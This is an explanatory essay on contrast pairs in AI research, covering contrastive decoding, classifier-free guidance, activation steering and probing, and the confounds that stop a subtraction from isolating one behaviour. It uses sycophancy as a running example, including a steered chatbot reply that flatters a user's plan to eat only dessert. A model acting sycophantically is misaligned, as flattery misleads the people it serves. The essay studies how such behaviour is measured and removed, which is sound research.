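# When subtracting a contrast pair isolates the behavior you want to remove

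## What a contrast pair is and four ways of subtracting one

A contrast pair is two inputs to an AI model, or two models run on the same input, that should differ in only one respect. Suppose a user writes that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asks a chatbot for its opinion. One reply calls this a great idea. Another explains that desserts are high in sugar, calories and fat, and advises against it. Both replies answer the same question, and they should differ only in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them rather than be accurate.

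Someone who wants a less sycophantic chatbot can feed the model the question with the flattering reply attached, then the question with the plain reply, and record the numbers the model computes each time. Much of what goes into those numbers is the same both times, including the question, the language, the chat format and the subject of dessert. Subtracting the second set of numbers from the first should cancel what they share and leave sycophancy. The person can then subtract this difference from the model's computation in later conversations, or check for it as a warning sign. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as isolating the representation of the target behavior "while canceling out other confounding variables". The two dessert replies come from that paper's examples of the method's results. The model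 wrote the flattering one after the researchers added a sycophancy difference to its computation, and the plain one after they subtracted it.

The target factor is the behavior or property that the subtraction should capture. A confound is any other property that differs systematically between the two sides of the pairs, so that it also survives the subtraction. The dessert replies differ in tone (cheerful versus sober) and topic (fun versus health), and either difference could be a confound. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of how models that take both images and text respond to ambiguous questions, warns that full-length replies may differ in length and wording, and that subtracting them may capture those differences along with the intended strategy.

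Researchers differ in how closely they match their pairs and in which part they vary. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions in which a user states a wrong belief, each with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. Panickssery and colleagues use multiple-choice questions whose two versions differ only in the answer letter at the end. The text pairs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) are even simpler, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *THESIS-MoE* (2026) holds the answer fixed and compares versions of a question with and without the user's stated belief, because a difference between two answers may mix sycophancy with their content.

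### The numbers inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "unicorn", which splits into "unic" and "orn". The model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If only two tokens were available, with logits of 3 and 1, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Raising both logits by the same amount would not change those probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between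 logits.

A language model turns incoming tokens into outgoing logits through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, or list of numbers, that passes up through the stack. In GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI, the list has 1,600 entries. Each layer reads the vectors, brings in information from other positions in the text, and adds its own result. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, explains that an activation is in effect a running total of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. A vector that a researcher adds halfway up the stack therefore becomes part of that total and passes to the later layers.

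An activation with 1,600 entries is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and the difference between two activations is an arrow from one point to the other. Methods that subtract activations assume that a behavior corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in this space. Barez and colleagues find good support for this assumption in the case of some concepts, but substantial evidence against it as a general rule.

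A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights so that the total is high for, say, positive film reviews and low for negative ones. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that predicts the property, but not whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing them with experiments that intervene on the model.

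Diffusion models, which generate images among other things, compute a different quantity, a prediction of noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images in varying amounts, and the network learns to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and these two steps repeat until an image remains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with structure and detail growing more coherent at each step. A text prompt or category label enters the network as an extra input, called the condition, and shifts the predictions toward images that match it.

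### Four methods

Contrastive decoding works on a language model's scores for the next token. Li and colleagues introduced it to make long generated texts less repetitive and less likely to wander off topic, faults more common in small models than in large ones. They run a large model, the "expert", and a small one, the "amateur", on the same text, and subtract the amateur's log-probabilities from the expert's. (At any one step, log-probabilities differ from logits only by an amount that is the same for every token.) The reference branch is the run whose predictions the method subtracts, and it need not come from a smaller model. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines contrastive decoding broadly, as a search for tokens by a weighted difference between two sets of logits, and includes a version in which one model predicts the next token with and without some supporting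 context.

The corresponding method in image generation is classifier-free guidance (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*). At every denoising step, the network predicts the noise once with the condition and once without it, and the program amplifies the difference between the two predictions. A single network can make both predictions because training sometimes omits the condition at random. The method is called classifier-free because an earlier form of guidance needed a separate image classifier.

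Activation steering does the subtraction on the model's internal activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations as it continued other texts. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with an average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The resulting direction is called a steering vector. Adding a sycophancy vector should make a model more sycophantic, and subtracting it should make it less so. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses a vector from about 2,000 pairs in this way.

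Contrastive probing reads a model's activations without changing its output. Its best-known form is Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method attaches both "Yes" and "No" to each question and, without being given the correct answers, looks for a direction along which the two versions are opposites, as a true statement and its negation should be. Burns and colleagues point out that the two versions differ in both their final word and their truth. Before the search, they cancel the effect of the word by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and they do the same for "No". A simpler contrastive probe uses the average difference between the two sides as its scoring direction. Barez and colleagues describe one built by asking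 whether the model is doing something dangerous and attaching "yes" and "no" as answers.

| Method | The two sides of the pair | Quantity for subtraction | Use of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Two models on the same text, or one model on two versions of the input | Logits or log-probabilities of the next token | Changes the output |
| Classifier-free guidance | One diffusion model with and without the condition | Noise predictions at each denoising step | Changes the output |
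| Activation steering | Two texts, one with the target behavior and one without it | Activations at a chosen layer, usually averaged over many pairs | Changes the output |
| Contrastive probing | The same question with opposite answers | Activations at a chosen layer | Reads a property |

When a method uses the difference to change the output, a multiplier called the contrast strength sets how much of the difference is applied. In work on diffusion models, this multiplier is called the guidance scale.

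Contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance compute a new difference at every token or denoising step. The difference therefore always reflects the text or image in progress, but each step requires an extra model run. A steering vector comes from a fixed set of pairs, and the same vector is usually applied in every conversation. Any confound in the pairs is then applied too, even in conversations unrelated to the pairs.

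### What isolation requires

A difference isolates its target factor if using it changes the target and nothing else. Any other change in behavior that the intervention causes is an off-target effect. When the aim is removal, the intervention must also leave none of the target behind. A method can meet one of these requirements but not another.

Adding a steering vector sometimes fails to increase the behavior it targets. Panickssery and colleagues measured how much probability a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave to the sycophantic option in multiple-choice questions. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the average, but it fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.60. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, as intended. Adding a vector did work for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and modification), raising the score for that behavior from 0.57 to 0.83.

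Off-target effects arise when the reference branch does something well. Li and colleagues wanted to subtract a small model's faults, but the small model can also spell words correctly. After "unic", both the large and the small model give "orn" a probability close to 0.99. The difference is almost zero, so subtraction alone would rank the correct ending below bad continuations. Li and colleagues therefore had to limit the choice to tokens with a fairly high probability under the large model.

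A subtraction that leaves some of the target behind is harder to notice. If you remove from every activation the direction a probe uses to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, that probe will fail. But if the model also encodes sentiment along another direction, a new probe can find it there, and later layers can still use it. Barez and colleagues warn that attempts to erase a concept may leave such residual information. One procedure they describe, Iterative Nullspace Projection, fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats with new probes.

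A probe doesn't change or remove any behavior, so for contrastive probing, isolation means that the probe's score depends only on the target factor. In Contrast-Consistent Search, a probe that scored statements by whether they end in "Yes" would separate the two sides of every pair, but its score would carry no information about which side is true.

Most interventions on a large model probably change something besides their target, so researchers set thresholds. A low contrast strength may leave most of the target behavior in place, and a high one can damage the text. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their multipliers after larger ones made open-ended answers worse. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports only strengths at which no more than 10% of replies are classed as neither sycophantic nor non-sycophantic, since a marked rise in such replies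 indicates that steering has harmed their quality. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) selects prompts for which steering a behavior changes that behavior by at least 1.5 times the largest effect that steering one behavior has on another. Prompts can pass this test even if a steering vector shifts some unrelated behavior by up to two thirds as much as its target.

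## The conditions under which a difference isolates one factor

Each side of a contrast pair gives a researcher a number, such as the logit of a certain token or the total from a linear probe. Suppose this number is a sum of five parts:

number = shared part + target effect + confound effects + interactions + noise

The shared part comes from everything the two sides have in common. An interaction is the extra effect, positive or negative, that appears when two or more factors occur together. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of coding prompts that combine instructions about format, persona and urgency, calculates the interaction by adding each instruction's separate effect to the baseline and subtracting the sum from the actual result. Noise is variation that favors neither side. A model gives nearly the same numbers each time it runs on a given text, so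 the noise comes mostly from the choice of texts.

Subtracting the negative side from the positive side cancels the shared part. The average over many pairs is then:

average difference = target effect + (confound effect × imbalance) + interactions + noise

Each confound has one middle term. A confound's imbalance is the share of positive sides that have it minus the share of negative sides that do.

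Suppose sycophancy raises the number by 2. Each answer also has a letter, and the letter A raises the number by 1.5. If A marks 80% of the sycophantic answers and 20% of the plain ones, the letter adds 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9 to the average difference. The total is 2.9, and nearly a third of it comes from the letter. Suppose also that individual pairs scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the average is 3 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so it is 0.3 with 100 pairs and 0.03 with 10,000. More pairs don't reduce the 0.9 from the letter, so the average gets closer to 2.9 rather than to the 2 that comes from sycophancy.

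Isolating sycophancy is harder when its effect depends on the letter. Suppose sycophancy raises the number by 2.5 in answers marked A and by 2 in the others. The extra 0.5 occurs on 80% of the positive sides, which adds another 0.4 to the average difference. If the researcher balances the letters, so that A marks half the answers on each side, the 0.9 disappears, but the average difference is 2.25. That is the average of the two effects, so it is too low for answers marked A and too high for the others.

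The same arithmetic applies to every entry of an activation, so a confound can change the direction of the difference as well as its length. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) compare the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". If the model encodes concepts linearly, the shape and the object cancel, and the difference is a mixture of the changes in attractiveness, color and texture. Other pairs in which only some of these change can help separate them. If two concepts change together in every pair, the pairs can't show which part of the difference belongs to which concept.

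Matching still removes a great deal of variation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measures a contrast between two conditions using Cohen's d, a difference in averages divided by a standard deviation. It reports a d of 0.502 when the conditions are matched on each test prompt, but only 0.0803 when the results are treated as two unrelated samples, because the standard deviation then includes differences among the prompts, which are much larger than the contrast.

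### Cognitive subtraction

This problem also arises in psychology. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders measured how quickly people respond to a signal, with and without having to choose between responses. He took the extra time as the duration of the choice, but had doubts about the method in 1868, after repeated experiments gave very different results. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, describe the same subtraction as a central tenet of modern brain research, where scientists subtract activity during a baseline task from activity during a task with one more component. Averaging over trials removes the other components only if they vary randomly and are uncorrelated with the component of interest. The answer letter in the example above fails this requirement.

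Cognitive subtraction, as brain researchers call the method, relies on an assumption called pure insertion. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes it as the idea that there are separable mental processes that, to a first approximation, do not influence each other. Friston and colleagues challenged this assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They studied the inferotemporal cortex, a region at the side of the brain that becomes active when people recognize objects. Retrieving a word's sound does not activate the region by itself, but it strongly changes the region's response to objects when people name them. Researchers who measured only the separate effect of word retrieval would wrongly conclude that the region is not involved in retrieval.

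Friston and colleagues proposed a factorial design as a remedy, which tests the factors in combination. An experimenter could show people either objects or colors, and ask them either to look or to name what they see. Subtracting the brain activity for colors from the activity for objects gives one difference for looking and another for naming. If pure insertion holds, the two differences are equal, and any gap between them is an interaction. The same design can repair contrast pairs, for instance by giving each sycophantic and each plain answer once with every letter.

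### Five conditions

The decomposition implies five conditions for isolation:

1. Only the target factor differs systematically between the two sides.
2. The target has the same effect in every context.
3. Effects add up in the quantity that the researcher subtracts.
4. The contrast strength stays in the range where effects still add up.
5. The pairs resemble the cases in which the researcher will use the difference.

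The two sides of a contrast should differ only in the target, and the worst violation is a confound that overlaps perfectly with it. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). The model answered "entailment" every time, even when "Alice is married to Bob" came before "Alice is married to Alice". To fix this, they built a steering vector from the average activation in successful cases minus the average in failures. But success on a contradiction almost always means answering "contradiction", so the vector mainly captured a preference for that label.

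When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to the types of contradiction the model had missed, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%. On entailment questions, which the model already answered well, the vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% by making the model answer "contradiction". A vector extracted from the direction in which the activations varied most similarly lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

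A partial imbalance can also hurt performance. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), drawing about 90% of the examples from one group of topics cut one averaging method's score by 46%. Even close matching may not determine which factor a pair captures. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a single pair of words can correspond to several concepts.

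A constant effect is a stricter requirement than the common claim that concepts are directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two versions of linearity. In the weaker version, changing a concept moves every activation in the same direction, but possibly by different distances. In the stronger version, the change adds the same vector every time. A steering vector with a fixed strength needs the stronger version, because if only the direction is constant, the same addition will be too small for some inputs and too large for others.

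The same vector can even have opposite effects on different questions. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from correct answers minus wrong ones and added it to one of Google's Gemma models, using questions about social bias and safety. The vector favored whichever answer the model had initially given more probability, correct or wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that such vectors follow the model's own probabilities for the answers rather than correctness. They ran this steering test on only one model, with fixed lists of possible answers, so the reversal may be less regular in open conversation.

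Whether effects add depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a vector raises the logit of one answer by 2 relative to the only alternative. If the two logits were equal beforehand, the answer's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the answer was already ahead by 3, its probability rises from 95% to 99%, and if it was behind by 4, from 2% to 12%. The effect on the logits is the same in all three cases, but the probability rises by 38, 4 and 10 percentage points. A researcher who subtracted probabilities would find an interaction that doesn't exist in the logits. Contrastive decoding avoids this problem by subtracting log-probabilities, so a factor that multiplies a token's probability by the same number in both runs cancels out.

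*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for steering, in which each unit of strength adds a constant to the log-odds of the target concept (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's). The derivation assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the model reads the target concept along that concept's direction.

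Real models only approximate this, because many nonlinear steps may separate the steered layer from the logits. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering works when the readout is roughly additive and the vector points toward the target tokens in the output. Steering has no effect when the concept is present in the activations but the vector lacks this alignment, and it causes unpredictable changes when the vector points toward unrelated tokens.

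The effect of a contrast also depends on its strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified language model in which each concept is a set of tokens and the logits change in exact proportion to the strength. As the strength rises, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens first become more likely and then less likely, as a few tokens take up most of the probability. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it, so a middle range may be useful because the target is prominent but the text still varies.

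In the same analysis, steering in either direction makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The simplified model has learned its training data perfectly, so any change to its predictions makes them worse. For small strengths, the increase in loss grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. In tests on eleven real models, the loss also grew in both directions from zero. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases. The exceptions occurred when punctuation marks displaced words related to the concept.

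At very high strengths, a real model's output stops depending on the prompt. The model rescales its activations to a standard size before computing the logits, so a large enough vector outweighs everything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the text clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the value that best expresses the concept within a set limit on lost quality.

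A difference can also fail because its pairs come from the wrong cases. Yu and colleagues made one correct-minus-wrong vector from 80 pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability, and another from 80 pairs in which it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, even though the pairs were labeled the same way. A vector meant to correct a model's mistakes is needed most on questions where a wrong answer is more probable, so pairs from questions the model answers well are a poor guide. Yuan and Vlachos's contradiction vector had a related problem, because it was harmless to other questions only while the researchers chose which questions to apply it to. A deployed system would need a way to make that choice itself.

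### Counterfactual pairs and separable concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most developed mathematical account of a clean pair. It treats a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", differ only in the value of one concept. Two concepts are causally separable if their values can occur in every combination. Language (English or French) and gender are separable because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, since a word can't become both French and Russian.

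Prompts can form pairs too, for example "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Call the target concept W and any concept separable from it Z. The pair is suitable if it meets two requirements:

- P(W = 1) is higher after the second prompt than after the first.
- P(Z given W) is the same after both prompts, for every Z.

A direction represents W if the activation differences of all suitable pairs point in that direction. Park and colleagues prove that adding more of it always makes W more likely, without changing the probabilities of Z for a fixed value of W.

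The proof concerns the last step of a language model, where the model computes each word's logit as the dot product of the activation and that word's vector. Adding a direction to the activation therefore changes the gap between the logits of "queen" and "king" by the dot product of that direction and the difference between the two word vectors. This dot product is positive for the male-to-female direction, so the logit of "queen" rises relative to that of "king". The same direction has a dot product of zero with the difference between the vectors for "King" and "king", so adding it does not affect capitalization.

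Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words were much more closely aligned with a common direction than the differences between random pairs were. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added the female direction after the words "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The logit gap between "King" and "king" did not change.

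These results don't yet validate the vectors that researchers usually build from prompts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that suitable prompt pairs are hard to find, and they obtained their own steering directions from word vectors. They did not study activations in intermediate layers, where steering usually takes place. Some features also lack natural pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which has no obvious opposite.

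The geometry is also open to doubt. Park and colleagues define their measure of angles so that separable concepts should be perpendicular, and they found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* critiques their paper and a later one on categories and hierarchies. It argues that perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. If so, finding them is weak evidence that a method has separated two concepts.

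Taimeskhanov and colleagues disagree with the prediction that other concepts stay constant. In their simplified model, some become less likely as the target becomes more likely. The disagreement is partly due to what each group measures. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the whole vocabulary into concepts that do not overlap, so the probabilities must add up to one, and a gain for the target means a loss for others. These concepts can't vary freely, so they are not separable in the sense of Park and colleagues. An off-target effect may therefore be unavoidable when the other concept excludes the target, but an effect on a separable concept suggests a flaw in the vector.

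### Different vectors with the same effect

If one vector produces exactly the intended change, other vectors would too. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from a linear approximation in which a small steering vector v changes the logits by about Jv. Here J (the Jacobian) is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. Suppose another nonzero vector u has no effect on the logits under this approximation, so that Ju = 0. Then J(v + u) = Jv, and steering with v + u has the same effect as steering with v. The same is true of v plus any multiple of u, so infinitely many vectors in different directions have the same effect. Behavior alone therefore can't identify one of them as the model's representation of the target.

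The approximation is good only for small strengths, because the error grows with the square of the strength. The argument also requires a direction that has no effect on the later layers. Since the table J changes from prompt to prompt, this must hold for every prompt in question.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that 86% to 94% of the dimensions in two models are inert, but this evidence is weak. They counted the dimensions in which activations varied over 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, at most 200 dimensions could have shown any variation, out of 2,048 in one model and 4,096 in the other. Adding a vector along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these dimensions match the ones J ignores.

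Their behavioral tests covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they compared a steering vector with the same vector plus a random perpendicular one. Classifier scores for the resulting texts differed little, with an average Cohen's d of 0.119 for a Llama model and 0.131 for a Qwen model. Values under 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

The logits were much less similar. In the Qwen model, the truthfulness vector moved them by 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 118, so the later layers clearly did not ignore the addition. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that in Qwen it moved the logits only 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one did. Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is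 about 1.41 times the length of either. The Llama ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are lower and give somewhat better support.

The tests therefore show that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that the vectors have the same effect on the model. Steering can still work, and Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". A given set of pairs still has only one mean difference, but that difference may contain a component that changes behavior on other prompts and not on the test prompts.

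## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a second set of predictions

Contrastive decoding compares a main model's predictions with those of a reference branch before choosing each token. One step works like this:

1. Run the main model and the reference branch on the text so far, so that each gives every token a logit.
2. Subtract the reference branch's logits from the main model's, using set weights.
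3. Discard every token that the main model considers implausible.
4. Pick a token from the rest, add it to the text, and repeat.

In the original version, Li and colleagues gave each token x this score:

score(x) = log p_main(x) − log p_ref(x), if p_main(x) ≥ α × p_max

Here p_main and p_ref are the probabilities from the two branches, and p_max is the highest probability the main model gives any token. Tokens below the cut-off get a score of minus infinity. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token is kept if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token.

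O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the cut-off but changed the score:

score(x) = (1 + β) × main logit − β × reference logit

A token's score is its main logit plus β times its gap, which is the main logit minus the reference logit. The contrast strength β is 0.5 in most of their experiments. When β is zero, the main model's predictions are unchanged. As β grows, the token ranking approaches that of the original formula, which uses only the gaps. Recent work such as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses the version with β.

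Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. With made-up logits and a strength of 0.5, the scores are:

| Token | Main logit | Reference logit | Gap | Score | Passes the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Canberra | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.25 | Yes |
| teapot | 0 | −9 | 9 | 4.5 | No |

The main model alone gives Sydney a probability of 62%, Canberra 37% and "teapot" 1%. The cut-off is a tenth of 62%, so "teapot" drops out despite having the highest score. Canberra then gets 56% and Sydney 44%. The original formula also chooses Canberra here, because Canberra has the larger gap of the two remaining candidates.

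### When the contrast favors a token

The contrast favors one token over another only if its gap is larger. To see this, write the scores of tokens A and B as their main logits plus β times their gaps, and subtract one from the other:

score(A) − score(B) = [main(A) − main(B)] + β × [gap(A) − gap(B)]

The first bracket is A's lead without the contrast, so the contrast adds β × [gap(A) − gap(B)] to it. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for models that describe images, but the algebra is the same for text. In the example, Canberra starts 0.5 behind and its gap is larger by 1.5, so it overtakes Sydney at any strength above one third. If the reference branch preferred Sydney by the same 0.5 as the main model, the gaps would be equal and no strength would correct the mistake.

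The condition doesn't depend on which token is correct. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a question whose clues point to bees. Both a large and a small model assign a high probability to "Bees", but only the large one also makes "Invertebrates" a likely answer, which is worse because many invertebrates can't fly. Suppose "Bees" has a logit of 5 in the main model and 4.5 in the reference branch, and "Invertebrates" has 4 and 1. The gaps are 0.5 and 3. At a strength of 0.5, "Bees" scores 5.25 and "Invertebrates" 5.5, so the contrast turns a 73% preference for the right answer into a 56% preference for the wrong one. The cut-off doesn't help, because the main model gives "Invertebrates" enough probability to pass it.

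Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness" and explain it by treating the contrast as an extrapolation. If every logit changed linearly with the logarithm of model size, the score would equal the logit of a larger, hypothetical model. With a main model of 65 billion parameters, a reference model of 1.5 billion and a strength of 0.5, the hypothetical model would have about 430 billion. But the logit of a rare word may rise steeply between the small and the large model and then level off, in which case linear extrapolation overestimates it. Chang and colleagues propose using models of intermediate size to estimate where each token's probability levels off.

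### The plausibility cut-off

Without a cut-off, the subtraction can favor nonsense tokens. In one example from Li and colleagues, the right continuation is "1961", but "NetMessage" has a larger difference in log-probability, at 10.6. The large model gives "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion, but the difference is large because the small model gives it a far lower one, 8 in 100 trillion. *PromptCD* (2026) warns of the same problem when the reference branch is the same model with a negative prompt.

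When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, the method's MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. The text no longer repeated itself at all, so a researcher who measured only repetition would have judged the change an improvement.

The cut-off also disables the contrast when the main model is confident. With α at 0.1, it excludes every other token once the top token's probability exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. This preserves easy correct choices, such as the ending of "unicorn", as well as confident mistakes. Li and colleagues argue that a large model usually gives good alternatives some probability when it is about to repeat itself or make a similar error. When it doesn't, contrastive decoding leaves the unwanted behavior in place.

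Discarding unlikely tokens affects the output separately from the subtraction. Min-p sampling, the method in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), discards tokens using a threshold relative to the most likely token, with no second set of predictions. Random sampling sometimes picks a bad token, and any such threshold makes this rarer. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes much of contrastive decoding's apparent benefit in image-reading models to this effect.

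The natural control is to keep the cut-off and set the contrast strength to zero, which O'Brien and Lewis did on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The cut-off alone improved accuracy when the model sampled one solution per problem, but not when it sampled many and took the majority answer. With a majority vote over 20 samples, the full method raised the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 68% to 74%. Their main experiments always pick the highest-scoring token, so the cut-off alone can't explain a gain there, because the main model's most likely token always passes it.

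### What the reference branch removes

A useful reference branch makes the main model's mistakes, but makes them more strongly. Suppose a token's ideal logit is t, the main model's logit is t + e, and the reference logit is t + ke, so that the reference error is k times as large. The score is then:

t + e × [1 − β(k − 1)]

At a strength of 0.5, the error stays the same if k is 1, halves if k is 2, and disappears if k is 3. If k is 5, the error is as large as it was originally, but in the opposite direction. If the two branches have unrelated errors of equal typical size, the subtraction makes the typical error about 1.6 times as large. *EpiCoDe* (2025) likewise concludes that the benefit depends on how much weaker the reference model is and how closely its errors correlate with the main model's.

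This fits the original experiments by Li and colleagues, who paired GPT-2 models of different sizes. Using the same model as the reference gave highly repetitive text, because there was no contrast to use. A reference model larger than the main one made the text worse. Pairing the largest model with the smallest as its reference worked best, with MAUVE scores of 0.92 to 0.94 on news, Wikipedia and stories. With a trigram model as the reference, which predicts each word from the two before it, the score was only 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that a trigram model makes too many other errors to reveal the large model's typical failures.

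The trigram score of 0.73 is weak evidence of bad writing, though the drop to 0.01 without the cut-off is much harder to dismiss. A lower MAUVE score doesn't always mean that human raters like the text less. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses one model and penalizes tokens that resemble the preceding text. On Wikipedia prompts, contrastive search had a lower MAUVE score (0.78 versus 0.91), but human raters preferred its text in 65% of comparisons and contrastive decoding's in 33%.

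Size is only one way to weaken a reference model. O'Brien and Lewis tried several reference branches with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GSM8K:

| Reference branch | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 56.8% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, fully trained | 49.9% |
| Same 7-billion-parameter model, 23% of the way through training | 56.8% |
| Same 7-billion-parameter model, 10% of the way through training | 57.0% |
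| Main model with wrong solutions as examples in its prompt | 52.0% |

The fully trained 7-billion-parameter model probably shares too many of the main model's skills, so subtracting its predictions penalizes those skills. The wrong examples may fail for a similar reason. They lowered the main model's own score only to 41.3%, so the model could still reason fairly well.

A reference branch can also be too weak. One method, DoLa, takes its reference predictions from an early layer of the main model. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of these predictions, or how evenly they spread probability over the vocabulary, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 trivia questions. The early layer's average entropy was 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The maximum for this vocabulary is about 11.76, so the early layer's predictions were almost uniform. Subtracting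 them lowers every token's score by nearly the same amount, which changes little.

Yu, Lee and colleagues instead skip a few middle layers and let the later ones finish the computation. On the trivia questions, this reference branch shared an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, compared with 0.43 for the early layer. They skip the layers whose removal most reduces accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Contrasting the full model with this branch raised the share of truthful answers on that test from 89% to 93%, while DoLa lowered it to 79%. It also raised the GSM8K score from 77% to 81%, so it helped with more than the factual errors used to choose the layers.

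The two models should also have similar training. Chang and colleagues point out that if the small model was trained on different text, the subtraction reverses its biases as well as its weaknesses. For example, if the small model mentions Biden much more often than the large model does, the contrast will favor Trump, even in a sentence about who was president in 2022. A small model from the same family is a better match because size is then the main difference.

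Other pairs give the subtraction a different target. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts the predictions of a model's original version from those of the version with further training, to separate the ability to follow instructions from general knowledge. Contrastive decoding has had little success where even the small model performs well. When Li and colleagues subtracted the predictions of a small summarization model, the summaries scored lower than with no contrast.

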